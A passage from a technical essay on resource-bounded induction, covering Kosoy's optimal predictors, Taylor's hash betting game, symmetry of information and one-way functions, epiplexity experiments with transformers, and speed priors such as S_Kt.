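For j = 1,000, this means testing programs of up to nine bits on a million questions each, which takes about 10^12 steps. The later version by Kosoy and Appel needs far fewer test questions, on the order of (log j)².

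The test questions come from a sampler, a fast program that produces pairs of a question x and an answer t. The questions must have approximately the right distribution, and the answers to each question must be right on average. A single answer may be far off. This does no harm, because

E[(P(x) − t)²] = E[(P(x) − f(x))²] + E[(t − f(x))²],

and the last term is the same for every program. In Taylor's game, t is a reward of 0 or 1 and the last term is 0.09. A program that always returns 0.9 therefore has an average error of 0.09. The error is 0.25 for a program that always returns 0.5, and 0.9 for one that always returns 0.

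A sampler for the game draws s2 first, computes s1 from it and then works out the reward, so it doesn't need to invert the hash. Hardly any of its test questions will contain the s1 that the agent sees, but to win, a program only has to do well on strings of the same kind.

Given such a sampler, Kosoy proves that the procedure is optimal among all polynomial-time estimators, even those that receive a short string of extra information for each problem size and budget. The definition of "optimal", from an earlier post by Kosoy (2015), is weaker than the strictest version because it requires the excess error to be small only in a weighted average over budgets, rather than for every budget. Each squaring of the budget counts equally in this average, so budgets between a thousand and a million have the same total weight as those between a million and a trillion.

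To get a form of Solomonoff induction, the sampler must cover all environments. It draws a random number n, then a random program of n bits, and runs the program for n steps on n coin flips. The first k bits of the output are the question and the next bit is the answer. The random programs are generators, but Kosoy's procedure uses them only to produce test questions, so it never has to compute how much weight to give each one after the observed history.

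The number n has to be large fairly often, or environments that need k² or k³ steps would drop out as k grows. Kosoy therefore sets the probability that n is at least j to log log(k+3) / log log(j+3) for j above k. This probability falls extremely slowly as j grows. For k = 100, with logarithms to base 2, n exceeds a million more than 60% of the time, and a procedure with a budget of a million must omit all those cases. To reduce the omitted share to 10%, the budget would have to be a number with about 180 million binary digits, so the theorem has little bearing on any budget that a real computer could have.

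### Does the procedure solve Taylor's game?

Kosoy says in *bounded solomonoff induction using optimal predictor schemes* that an agent using this procedure would choose the right action in Taylor's game. The expected reward is easy to compute, so an optimal estimator must come close to it. But the theorem guarantees a low error only on average over all the random programs, and Taylor's game is one of them. Kosoy's conclusion therefore also requires the procedure to be optimal for each particular environment. She says this is likely to be a theorem, but that she has not worked out the details of the proof.

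Kosoy and Appel later proved that, given enough extra information, an optimal estimator remains optimal when a fast algorithm changes how much each question counts. This doesn't obviously fill the gap. Singling out one environment would require weighting each history by its probability in that environment divided by its probability in the whole mixture, and the probability in the mixture may take too long to compute.

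For Taylor's game, a more direct argument looks promising. A fast test can recognise a history of the game by hashing the past values of s2 and checking that about nine in ten match. If the procedure gave action 1 the wrong value on such histories, we could add a rule that returns 0.9 whenever the test succeeds. Because the game makes up a roughly constant share of the mixture, this rule would lower the average error by more than optimality allows. This assumes that most environments with such a history continue in the same way.

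It also assumes that action 1 is common enough in the questions. An agent that has settled on action 0 takes action 1 in round 1,000 with probability about 1 in 2,000. An estimate of 0.5 or less instead of 0.9 has a squared error of at least 0.16, but because action 1 is so rare, this may add as little as 0.00008 to the average within the game. A guarantee about the average in the limit does not rule out an error of this size by round 1,000, so the agent again has to explore enough.

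If the hash behaves like a random function, the expected reward is no longer easy to compute, because it is zero in the 3.7% of rounds where no input hashes to s1. As long as no fast program can recognise those rounds, 0.9 is still the best fast estimate and the agent still chooses correctly.

### Two prices for one bet

An agent that uses direct estimates and also predicts s2 now has two conflicting probabilities for the same event. In round 20, its direct estimate that action 1 will pay is 0.9. Its predictions of s2 still imply a probability of 0.00000095. The law of total probability requires the two to agree:

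P(reward = 1 | s1, a) = Σ P(s2 | s1, a) × P(reward = 1 | s1, a, s2).

Predicting the reward before s2 merely hides the conflict. The reordered inductor satisfies the law only because its probabilities imply that s2 carries no information about the reward, which the agent can refute by hashing s2 once.

Philosophers often object to incoherent probabilities because a bookmaker can exploit them. Suppose the agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if some event happens, at a price equal to its own estimate of the event's probability. The bookmaker sells it a ticket on a reward of 1 for 0.9, then buys from it a ticket on the matching string for 0.00000095. She keeps nearly 0.9 whether or not the string appears, since the two payouts cancel if it does and neither ticket pays if it doesn't.

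But she has to know the matching string to name the second ticket, and finding that string means inverting the hash. She could buy tickets on all 1,048,576 strings instead, but together they cost 1 and pay 1, so she gains nothing. If she bought tickets on a thousand random strings, she would hold the right one less than once in a thousand rounds.

She could also ask for a single ticket that pays if the hash of s2 equals s1. This event takes a few words to describe and is the same event as getting a reward of 1 for action 1. The agent must therefore use its direct estimate here too. If it used the sum over strings, it would offer the same ticket at two very different prices.

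Kosoy and Appel prove a general version of this protection. Suppose a fast bettor sees the question x and the estimate P(x), then chooses a stake S between −1 and 1. A positive stake is a bet that the estimate is too high. The bettor's expected profit is δ = E[(P(x) − f(x)) × S]. If δ is above zero, the estimator P − δS has a squared error at least δ² lower than P's. Since P is optimal, δ² is at most ε(k), so the expected profit is at most √ε(k). An excess error ε(k) of 0.0001 would limit the expected profit to at most 0.01 per round.

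Kosoy and Appel also show that if two events cannot both happen, the sum of their optimal estimates is a good estimate of the probability that one or the other happens. In Taylor's game, we can divide a match into the case where s2 begins with 0 and the case where it begins with 1. If the hash hides the first bit, each case gets an estimate of 0.45, and the sum is 0.9. This works for a few events at a time, but the guarantee allows a small error for each event, and over 2^i separate strings these errors can add up to more than the whole probability.

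The agent has no such protection against a faster bookmaker. Suppose the agent can compute about 140 hashes and starts searching only when it can try every remaining ending of s2. After ten of the 20 bits have appeared, 1,024 endings are possible, so the agent has not started searching and still puts 0.9 on a reward of 1 and 0.5 on each value of the next bit. A bookmaker who can compute 1,024 hashes looks for an ending that matches. If she finds one, she sells a ticket on the reward for 0.9 and buys a ticket on that ending's first bit for 0.5, which guarantees her at least 0.4. If she finds none, she sells only the ticket on the reward and keeps the 0.9. A modest advantage in speed is enough this late in the string. At the start she would need to compute more than a million hashes, and in round 100 about 10^30.

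### When the agent has a second move

In Taylor's game the agent can ignore s2 because it has nothing left to decide once s2 appears. A second move changes this. After seeing s1, the agent either stays out and receives 0.5, or enters. In both cases it then sees s2. If it entered, it names a bit, and it receives 1 if s2 hashes to s1 and the named bit is the last bit of s2, and 0 otherwise. If the last bit is a hard-core bit, the best fast strategy is to enter and copy the last bit of s2, which earns 0.9.

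| How the agent values entering in round 20 | Value | First move |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts s2 and plans from there | 0.00000095 | Stays out |
| Ignores s2 | 0.45 | Stays out |
| Averages past rewards, earned while naming random bits | 0.45 | Stays out |
| Works out what copying the last bit would have earned in past rounds | 0.9 | Enters |

Predicting the reward before s2 is no longer straightforward, because the reward depends on a move the agent makes after seeing s2. That second move is easy because, once s2 is visible, a fast hypothesis can hash it and predict that copying its last bit earns a reward whenever the strings match. The first move is harder, since its value depends on what the agent will do at the second.

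Past rewards reflect the agent's past behaviour, so their average can mispredict the next reward when that behaviour changes. Suppose the agent has entered 20 times and named random bits, earning 0.45 on average, and has now learned to copy the last bit. Its average over all entries will rise above 0.5 after about three more. But the agent enters only when it explores, and with Taylor's exploration rate, three more entries take about 400 times as many rounds as have already passed. The average can also be too high. If an agent used to copy the last bit and is about to start naming random bits, its average is still 0.9, but it will earn 0.45.

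A better method is to apply the agent's current rule for the second move to the strings it has already seen. For each past round, the agent hashes the recorded s2, checks whether it matches s1, and works out what copying the last bit would have earned. This gives 0.9 immediately, and it can use rounds the agent stayed out of. The method works only if the agent knows how the reward depends on the strings and its moves, and if the choice to enter doesn't influence which strings appear.

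Kosoy's procedure has a problem here if the sampler has to simulate the agent itself. An agent with a budget of j spends on the order of j⁴ steps on a single estimate. The sampler runs each random program for at most j steps (or k, if k is larger), so a program that reproduced the agent's second decision would not finish in time. One could replace the second decision with a simple rule, such as copying the last bit, and estimate the value of entering under that rule. The agent would then choose a plan for both moves at the start.

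### Bets with no track record

Suppose that after 1,000 rounds of Taylor's original game, a new action becomes available that gives a reward of 1 if the strings do not match. The agent has no past rewards for this action. Planning through s2 would value the action at almost 1, when the correct value is 0.1. If the agent knows the reward rule, it can apply the rule to the 1,000 recorded pairs of strings and find that about 100 of them would have given a reward of 1.

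In the very first round, there are no recorded strings either. An agent that knew the program behind the game could still use it to simulate rounds, and the average reward for action 1 over 10,000 of them would typically be within 0.003 of 0.9. Without past rounds or a program to simulate, a direct estimate can be based only on the inductor's initial weights.

Kosoy and Appel prove that some problems of this kind have no optimal estimator. One example is a yes-or-no problem with exactly one question of each size, which no fast program can answer correctly for all large sizes. For each size, either the estimator that always returns 0 or the one that always returns 1 is exactly right. An optimal estimator would have to do nearly as well as both, so its estimate would have to be close to the true answer for every large size. Rounding the estimate to 0 or 1 would then solve the problem quickly,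 which is impossible by assumption.

Kosoy and Appel show that every problem has an optimal estimator, in the weaker sense that averages over budgets, if the estimator may receive a short string of extra information for each size and budget. The string contains the best program of the permitted length, and there may be no way to compute which program that is.

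## Why the order of observation matters when time is limited

Taylor's agent sees the hash s1, places its bet, and only then sees s2. Suppose the environment drew the strings in the same way but showed s2 first, and the agent had to bet on whether s1 would match the hash of s2. The agent's ordinary way of planning would then work. A fast hypothesis could hash s2 and predict with probability 0.9 that the result will appear as s1, so action 1 would have a value of 0.9. If the agent estimated this value from a thousand samples, about 900 of them would match. An agent with unlimited time would bet correctly in either order.

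### Symmetry of information

The entropy of a random quantity X, written H(X), is the lowest average log loss that any predictor can achieve on it, however long it takes. H(Y|X) is the lowest average loss on Y for a predictor that already knows X. The probability of a pair is P(x) × P(y|x), and it is also P(y) × P(x|y). Taking logarithms and averaging gives

H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(X,Y) = H(Y) + H(X|Y).

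The total loss on two observations doesn't depend on which comes first. This rule is called symmetry of information, and it holds exactly for entropy.

A similar rule holds for individual strings. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, and K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x. The sum K(x) + K(y|x) equals K(y) + K(x|y) up to an error that grows like the logarithm of the strings' complexity. *Space-bounded online Kolmogorov complexity is additive* (Bauwens and Marchenko, 2025) attributes this error partly to the fact that no program can compute K.

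A program for x followed by a program for y given x prints the pair, so K(x,y) is at most K(x) + K(y|x), plus a few bits to mark where the first program ends. For the reverse inequality, let m be K(x,y) and list every pair that some program of at most m bits prints. The list has fewer than 2^(m+1) entries. Suppose about 2^k of them have x as their first element.

- To pick out y among the partners of x takes about k bits, so K(y|x) is at most about k.
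- Fewer than 2^(m+1−k) strings have that many partners. To pick out x among them takes about m − k bits, so K(x) is at most about m − k.

Together that makes about m bits, as the rule requires. But making the list means running every program of up to m bits for as long as it takes, and for m = 110 there are more than 10^33 of them. Hirahara, Lu and Nanashima (2024), in *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, note that Andrei Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin's original proof relies on such an exhaustive search, which is why the proof doesn't carry over to programs with a time limit.

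### Round 100 in both orders

Round 100 of the hash betting game shows how large the effect can be. Assume again that no two strings have the same hash. A predictor that reads s2 first loses 100 bits on it, because s2 is random. It then hashes s2, assigns probability 0.9 to the result and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over all strings. It loses 0.15 bits if the strings match and 103.3 bits if they don't, for an average of 10.5 bits. The total of 110.5 bits is the entropy of the pair, so no predictor can do better on average.

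A predictor that reads s1 first also loses 100 bits on it, since s1 is random too. If it has unlimited time, it inverts the hash and loses another 10.5 bits on s2. A fast predictor that guesses s2 instead loses another 100 bits.

| Order and predictor | Loss on the first string | Loss on the second string | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| s2 then s1, fast | 100 | 10.5 | 110.5 |
| s1 then s2, unlimited time | 100 | 10.5 | 110.5 |
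| s1 then s2, fast, guesses all of s2 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| s1 then s2, fast, searches for the last 16 bits | 100 | 85.6 | 185.6 |

The difference between 200 and 110.5 bits, 89.5 bits, measures the hidden information in the round. In nine rounds out of ten, s1 determines all 100 bits of s2, but the fast predictor still loses 100 bits on s2, which adds an average of 90 bits per round. The difference is half a bit less than 90 because even a predictor with unlimited time loses half a bit to uncertainty over whether the strings match.

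The amount of hidden information depends on the time limit. The bounded inductor is fast enough to search for the last 16 bits of s2 in this round, which lowers the hidden information from 89.5 to 75.1 bits. Each doubling of its speed removes another 0.9 bits.

The hash function matters too. If h copied the first 50 bits of s2 into s1 and scrambled only the rest, a fast predictor could read those 50 bits directly. Its total loss without searching would be about 155.5 bits, and 45 bits would stay hidden.

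### Why symmetry would break a one-way function

Bauwens and Marchenko cite a 1993 paper by Luc Longpré and Sarah Mocas, among other work, for the conclusion that symmetry of information and one-way functions are incompatible when programs have a time limit.

K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t grows like a fixed power of the length of x. Let f be a one-to-one, one-way function from n-bit strings to n-bit strings, and let x be a random n-bit string.

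1. Given x, a program of constant length computes f(x). A fast description of x followed by f(x) therefore takes about n bits.
2. f(x) is also a random string, so describing it alone nearly always takes about n bits. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself.
3. If symmetry held up to a logarithmic error, then describing f(x) and afterwards x would also take about n bits in total. That leaves at most c·log₂ n bits for x given f(x), for some constant c.
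4. There are fewer than 2n^c programs that short. Run each of them on f(x) for t steps, apply f to whatever it prints, and stop when the result is f(x).

If symmetry held, the search in step 4 would find x quickly. For n = 1,000 and c = 2, it tries about two million programs of up to 20 bits. But f is one-way, so a search this fast must nearly always fail, and symmetry cannot hold. Without a time limit, x has a short description given f(x), namely a program that tries every n-bit string until f gives the right output.

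The argument rules out only very short descriptions. To cover programs of up to 50 bits, step 4 would have to try 2^51 of them, so a fast description of that length might exist without making f easy to invert. The harder f is to invert, the longer the descriptions the argument rules out. If inverting the hash in round 100 takes around 2^100 steps and testing one program takes a million steps, then a fast description of s2 given s1 must typically have at least 79 bits. Otherwise, the search would invert the hash in fewer than 2^100 steps.

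### When symmetry fails, one-way functions exist

The converse is also true if one looks at typical strings. Hirahara and colleagues consider randomised programs, which may flip coins and only have to print the string with probability 2/3. Let rK^t(x) be the length of the shortest such program that runs within t steps. They prove that one-way functions do not exist if and only if, for every fast generator of pairs (x, y), the inequality

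rK^t(x|y) ≤ rK^t(x,y) − rK^t(y) + log t

holds for nearly all pairs, at infinitely many lengths, once t is large enough. If it failed noticeably often for just one generator at every large length, one-way functions would have to exist.

A 2023 paper by Hirahara, Rahul Ilango and three colleagues had already proved this for a looser kind of description, in which the program may depend on random bits that the sender and the receiver share. For randomised programs without shared bits, the 2023 proof gave only one-way functions that withstand somewhat slower attackers, because it wasted on the order of (log n)³ bits. At n = 1,000 that is around 1,000 bits, compared with 10 for log₂ n, and no fast algorithm can try all programs that long. The 2024 proof avoids this loss. Its main lemma is that if a fast algorithm can accurately predict the next bits of a source, then fast algorithms can also compress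 the source's output to almost the theoretical minimum length and decompress it.

The theorem allows t to be any power of n, while a bounded inductor has a fixed limit, such as n² steps. For such an inductor, order can matter even if one-way functions do not exist. For example, if a function takes n steps to compute and n³ to invert, an inductor limited to n² steps cannot recover the input from the output, though one allowed n³ steps could.

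Nor does a short fast description, such as a seed together with its pseudorandom generator, guarantee that a fast predictor will do well. Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues (2024), in *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension*, extend this observation to infinite sequences. They imagine a gambler who bets on every bit at slightly unfair odds. If the gambler divides her money according to a predictor's probabilities and the predictor loses L bits over the first n, her starting capital has grown by a factor of

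2^(sn − L),

where s = 1 means fair odds and a smaller s means worse ones. The lowest s at which some fast gambler can still get arbitrarily rich is roughly the loss per bit of the best fast next-bit predictor.

John Hitchcock and N. V. Vinodchandran showed in 2004 that this number is never below the rate at which fast programs can compress the sequence, and asked whether the two are always equal. Nandakumar and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, the gap between them can come arbitrarily close to 1 bit per bit of the sequence. In such a sequence, nearly all of a fast predictor's loss comes from hidden information.

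A bounded inductor cannot in general find out how much hidden structure its history contains, because fast algorithms are bad at measuring the length of the shortest program that quickly produces a given string. The easiest estimate is to answer n for every string of n bits, which is correct to within d·log₂ n bits for all but about one string in n^d. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* shows that any fast algorithm that does even slightly better could be used to invert one-way functions.

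### Limiting memory instead of time

Symmetry of information still holds if programs have limited memory but unlimited time, because a program that tries every possibility in turn can reuse the same memory for each attempt. In round 100 of the game, it needs only a 100-bit counter for the candidate strings, a copy of s1 and enough memory to compute one hash. It would take up to 2^100 attempts, but it would find the matching string and lose 110.5 bits in either order.

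Bauwens and Marchenko prove that this holds even when prediction alternates between two programs. One program predicts the even-numbered bits of a string from the odd-numbered bits before them, and the other predicts the odd-numbered bits from the even ones. Together they describe the whole string, but they can be much longer than the shortest single program that does so. Earlier work by Bauwens and by Andrei Muchnik shows that, with no limits on computation, the two programs for some sequences need at least 0.415n bits more than one program for the first n bits.

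The excess almost disappears when memory is limited instead of time. If a program of k bits prints an n-bit string using s bits of memory, then there are two alternating programs that use s + 6n bits of memory, plus a constant, and have a combined length of at most k plus a logarithmic term. The proof starts from a predictor that considers all n-bit strings with descriptions of at most k bits. It calculates what share of the strings that match the bits so far continue with a 1. Its total loss on the string is at most about k bits. Bauwens and Marchenko split this loss between the even-numbered and odd-numbered bits, and turn each part into a program whose length is about that part of the loss. The predictor can count the strings one by one, which takes a very long time but little memory.

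The result matters for agents because an agent's history also alternates between actions it chooses and observations it receives. According to the paper, no version of the result with a time limit is possible if one-way functions exist.

### Time-bounded entropy

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a form of entropy for predictors with limited time. They consider programs that can do two things within a time limit T, namely draw a random string from a distribution and calculate the probability of any given string. For a random string X, they choose the program P that minimises

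length(P) + average loss of P on X.

The average loss of this best program is the time-bounded entropy of X. They call the program's length the epiplexity of X (short for "epistemic complexity") and interpret it as the amount of structure that a predictor with this much time can learn. The same sum of loss and length appears in the dominance guarantee, where a mixture's loss never exceeds the loss of a hypothesis plus that hypothesis's length.

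Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and hardly any epiplexity, because the best program gives every string the same probability. Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom strings have nearly the same values of both, even though their ordinary entropy is at most the length of the seed.

For pairs of strings, the order affects only the conditional entropies. In round 100, a program can draw s2 first, compute s1 from it, and then print s1 before s2. It can also calculate the probability of any pair with a single hash. The time-bounded entropy of the pair is therefore about 110.5 bits, whichever string comes first. The other 89.5 bits appear only when a predictor has to predict s2 after seeing s1.

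Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let X be a random n-bit string and Y = f(X), where f is a one-way function without collisions. Writing H for time-bounded entropy with a polynomial time limit, they show that for every constant c and all sufficiently large n,

H(Y) + H(X|Y) > H(X) + H(Y|X) + c·log n.

H(X) and H(Y) are both n up to a constant, because both strings are random, and H(Y|X) is at most a constant, because f is fast to compute. H(X|Y) cannot be small, because drawing x from a fast program with a low enough loss would invert f too often, as in the hash betting game. Like the search through short programs, this argument proves only that the gap is larger than any multiple of log n. The figure of 89.5 bits for round 100 depends on the stronger assumption that no method does much better than guessing.

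The second result is about Bayes' theorem, by which P(x) × P(y|x) equals P(y) × P(x|y). If a fast model can predict either string from the other, and predicts f(x) well from x, it must violate this equality for at least one x, by a factor that grows faster than any power of n. In round 100, a fast predictor gives a matching pair a probability of about 0.9 × 2^(−100) when it reads s2 first and 2^(−200) when it reads s1 first, which differ by a factor of about 10^30.

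A fast predictor can avoid violating Bayes' theorem by predicting less accurately. If it treated both strings as coin flips regardless of their order, it would satisfy the theorem, but with a loss of 200 bits either way. The direct reward estimate and the predictions of s2 conflict in the same way, and there too the predictor can become consistent by ignoring useful information.

### Experiments with trained networks

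Finzi and colleagues also estimated both quantities by training neural networks, mostly transformers of the kind used in language models. They used the trained network's loss on new data as the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is harder to estimate, because storing all of a network's weights would take far more bits than the network has learned. One method adds up how far the loss was above its final value throughout training. They justify this by symmetry of information between the network and its training data, but concede that the rule doesn't extend to programs with a time limit. The other method avoids this problem by describing the network through a training run on artificial data from a second network, but it takes two to ten times as long. The simpler method usually gave estimates several times larger, though the two methods mostly ranked data sets in a similar order.

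**Cellular automata.** An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A fixed rule, one of 256 possible, sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. The networks saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Three rules gave different results.

| Rule | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
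| 15 (periodic) | Loss fell quickly and then levelled off | Low | Low |
| 30 (chaotic) | No progress | As high as possible | Almost none |
| 54 (complex) | Loss kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

The first row determines the last in all three cases, so the ordinary conditional entropy of the last row given the first is zero. A short program can compute the last row under rule 30 almost instantly, since 48 steps on 64 cells take only 3,072 cell updates. Finzi and colleagues describe rule 30's output as intractable to predict with limited computation, but the limit in this experiment came from the networks, which had at most nine layers and had to give the final row without writing out the rows in between.

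In another experiment, they trained networks on 64 steps of rule 54 and let some of them write out every fourth row before predicting the final one. With little computing time, the networks that wrote out rows did worse than those that predicted the final row directly. Above a certain amount of computing time, they suddenly did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped, probably because they had learned to apply the rule step by step. Writing out fewer rows gave no advantage.

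To test the effect of order, Finzi and colleagues trained networks on pairs of rows eight steps of rule 30 apart, with each row closed into a ring. The networks reached the lowest possible loss when the earlier row came first, but not when the later row came first.

Eight steps of rule 30 are easy to undo if you can see the whole final row, even though this setup resembles the hash betting game and Finzi and colleagues say that rule 30 is believed to be one-way. The rule sets each cell to the old value of its left neighbour, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour was 1. If you know two adjacent cells of the old row, you can use the new row to work out the next cell to the left, and so on around the ring. Trying all four values for the first two cells therefore yields every possible previous row. Going back eight steps takes at most about 87,000 passes around the ring, however many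 cells it has. Order clearly affected these networks in the experiment, but that doesn't show that it would hinder every fast method.

In a related experiment, Finzi and colleagues had networks predict four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, with up to five cells of the starting row hidden. With h cells hidden, the loss eventually fell to its minimum of h bits, and the computing time needed to reach it grew exponentially with h. This is consistent with a network that tries all 2^h possible starting rows and drops those that conflict with the cells it has already seen. A hypothesis that hashes every remaining ending of s2 works in much the same way.

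Some missing information is much easier to recover. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of 512 symbols from a random table of the probabilities that each of eight symbols would follow another. They gave the network only part of the table. It learned to use that part and estimate the rest from the sequence, and its loss matched the best that this combined strategy can achieve. The program that generated the data never had to estimate any of the table, because it had all of it.

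Order also matters in natural data. In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024), which Finzi and colleagues cite, Vassilis Papadopoulos, Jérémie Wenger and Clément Hongler found that language models reach a lower loss on English text when they read it from left to right than backwards. An ideal predictor would have the same total loss in either direction.

Finzi and colleagues then tested chess, where it is clearer why one direction should be harder. They took games from the website Lichess and wrote each one either as the list of moves followed by the final position, or as the final position followed by the moves. Anyone who knows the rules can work out the final position from the moves, but recovering the moves from the position requires guesswork. They trained networks with between 1 million and 160 million parameters on about 5 billion characters. Both the time-bounded entropy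 and the epiplexity were higher when the position came first. There was no difference for networks trained with little computing time, probably because they had learned only surface patterns common to both formats.

They then trained a network of each kind further on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. One was to find the best moves in difficult chess puzzles, and the other was to sort positions into nine classes by which side was better and by how much. The networks did equally well on the puzzles, but the one that had seen the position first was clearly better at judging positions, even though its format had the higher prediction loss. The researchers suggest that it had to learn more about the board to guess the moves, but they caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task.

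The other experiments measure only how well a network predicts. The puzzles come closest to measuring decisions, since the network has to output a move. But it was trained on examples that contained the correct moves, so it could learn the correct move directly, much as an agent does with a direct reward estimate. None of these networks chose its answers by summing over predictions of what it would see next, as Taylor's agent does.

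## Limiting the program that generates the data: the speed prior and AIXItl

In round 100 of the hash betting game, a program that draws s2 first can print both strings almost instantly, even though no fast predictor can compute s2 from s1. The bounded inductor excludes that program because it limits the time for predicting the data. If the limit applies to producing the data instead, the hypotheses are generators, and they include the environment the agent is in.

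### A generator that plays the game

The generator needs only a few instructions for each round. It draws s2, sets s1 by the rule of the game and prints s1. Then it reads the agent's action and prints s2 and the reward.

Suppose again that no two strings have the same hash in round 20. The generator can print a particular s1 by hashing the one string that leads to it, which has probability 0.9 × 2^(−20), or by drawing s1 at random, which has probability 0.1 × 2^(−20). Given s1, the matching string has probability 0.9, and the other 1,048,575 strings share the remaining 0.1. An agent that plans by summing over all values of s2 now values action 1 at 0.9. The direct reward estimate is also 0.9, so the agent no longer assigns two different values to the same action.

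Exact updating would quickly favour the generator. By round 40, its advantage over next-bit predictors that search for the last few bits of s2 adds up to about 500 bits, so it would overtake them even if its program were 500 bits longer.

However, computing the probability of 0.9 takes a long time. Before s2 appears, the agent has to invert the hash to work out which coin flips would have led the generator to print s1.

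A commenter on *A problem with resource bounded Solomonoff induction and unpredictable environments* attributed part of the problem to the difference between sampling s2 given s1 and calculating its probability. In this game, only sampling s2 for a fixed s1 is hard. Once a round is over, the agent can compute the probability of the pair with one hash and update the generator's weight. With other generators, such as one that stretches a random seed into a long string, no fast algorithm can compute even the weight.

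### The speed prior

Jürgen Schmidhuber objected that Solomonoff's universal prior gives high probability to some data that take extremely long to compute. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) he proposed the speed prior instead, which he published separately in 2002. He based it on the requirement that the total probability of all data that cannot be computed within t steps should be inversely proportional to t.

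His definition uses a method that runs all programs in phases. Phase i runs every program of at most i bits, and a program of L bits gets 2^(i−L) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. The speed prior of a string x is a sum over all phases. Phase i contributes 2^(−i) times the sum of 2^(−length) over the programs that print x in that phase.

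Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that up to a constant factor this equals

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2·length(p)) / time(p, x),

where time(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x. They also propose a variant that counts the length only once:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)) / time(p, x).

Under S_Kt, doubling a program's running time lowers its weight as much as adding one bit to its length, and a thousandfold slowdown lowers it as much as adding about ten bits. The length includes any random bits the program reads, so a generator and its coin flips together count as one program. Filan and colleagues prove that under S_Kt, strings that take more than t steps to compute have a total probability of at most 1/t, so all the strings that take over a trillion steps together have at most a trillionth of the probability.

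Speed priors penalise the time it takes to produce the data, which may be far shorter than the time it takes to predict them. For example, a pseudorandom generator might expand a 256-bit seed into a million bits. If its program is 200 bits long and runs for 2^30 steps, S_Kt loses at most 200 + 256 + 30 = 486 bits on the whole string, while a bounded inductor loses about a million.

Schmidhuber argued that if the speed prior governs our universe, the apparent randomness in neutron decay must come from a short and fast program, and physicists should look for that program. He conceded that there is no known limit on how long the search would take. So neutron decay could be pseudorandom, as he predicted, and still be as unpredictable as coin flips for every fast predictor.

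A commenter on the forum post *Efficient Induction* thinks the enormous amount of computation physics requires flatly refutes the speed prior. I don't think this alone refutes it, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time. A universe that took 10^120 steps to compute would incur a penalty of about 400 bits under S_Kt. This would count against that universe only if a much faster program explained the same observations and was less than 400 bits longer. The post suggests penalising hypotheses by the logarithm of their running time, which is nearly the same rule as S_Kt.

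### How well speed priors predict, and how long they take

The main theorem of Filan and colleagues concerns random data whose probabilities a fast program can calculate, at least up to a constant factor. Suppose a predictor that knows these probabilities makes L errors on average over the first n bits. A predictor based on S_Kt then makes at most

2D + 2√(L·D)

more, where D grows only like log n. If D is 50 and the informed predictor makes 10,000 errors, S_Kt makes at most 1,514 more. When a fast program determines the sequence completely, L is 0 and the number of errors grows no faster than log n.

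| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on a sequence that a fast program determines | At most of order log n | At most of order log n |
| Extra errors on random data with quickly calculable probabilities | Unknown | At most of order √(n log n) |
| Time to approximate the prior of any string | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| Time on a sequence that a fast program determines | Polynomial | Exponential |

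The proof fails for S_Fast on random data because each random bit a program reads counts twice. Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast has no comparable guarantee for such data.

S_Kt takes longer to compute than S_Fast because some long programs finish almost immediately. A program of k+1 bits may need only k+1 steps, so after k phases the programs not yet counted can still contribute about 2/(k+1) to the total. The prior of an n-bit string can be about as small as 2^(−n), so a good approximation may need around 2^n phases, and phase k takes more than 2^k steps. With S_Fast, the contribution still missing after k phases is at most 2^(−k), so about 2n phases are enough.

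Neither prior has a polynomial-time approximation that is accurate on every string. As in Putnam's argument, a fast program could use such an approximation to print a sequence that always contradicts the approximation's predictions, but the loss bound allows only about log n errors on any sequence that a fast program prints. This result doesn't depend on whether one-way functions exist.

The polynomial time in the table can also be misleading, because the bound on the time to approximate S_Fast contains a factor of 2^(2L), where L is the length in bits of a program that produces the sequence. For the pseudorandom sequence with its 456-bit program, this factor is 2^912, and a predictor that ran that long could try every seed many times.

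S_Kt is slow, but it covers every polynomial time limit at once, so nobody has to choose one. Filan and colleagues contrast it with a method that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989. Vovk's predictor runs in polynomial time, but as with the bounded inductor, one has to fix a limit on the running time of its hypotheses in advance, and it can miss distributions that take longer to calculate.

The theorem about random data doesn't cover the hash betting game. If a program could quickly calculate the probability of any partial history, even only to within a constant factor, we could use it to invert the hash by finding the matching string piece by piece.

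A similar bound still holds for the game, although Filan and colleagues do not discuss it. In the sum for S_Kt, the terms for the game's generator and the coin flips that make it print x add up to at least the true probability of x, multiplied by 2^(−length) for the generator's program and divided by its longest running time. If the program is 500 bits long and takes at most 2^40 steps to print the whole history, S_Kt's total excess loss is at most 540 bits on average. In any round where S_Kt gives a match a probability below one half, its expected excess loss is at least 0.53 bits. On average, there can be only about 1,000 such rounds, and after that an agent that used S_Kt would nearly always take action 1. But the agent would have to invert the hash to compute these predictions.

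### Universal extrapolation

Worst-case computing time may exaggerate the difficulty, since an agent only has to handle the data its environment produces. In 1990 Impagliazzo and Levin suggested that if one-way functions did not exist, a single fast algorithm might be able to continue typical strings from every fast generator. They called this universal extrapolation but gave few details. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) supplies a definition and proofs.

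Suppose we run a universal machine on t coin flips and stop it after t steps. Let Q(x) be the probability that it has printed x. Q is a time-limited version of the universal prior, and it is a mixture over programs that generate the data. Universal extrapolation means sampling the next few bits after x with probabilities close to those Q assigns them given x.

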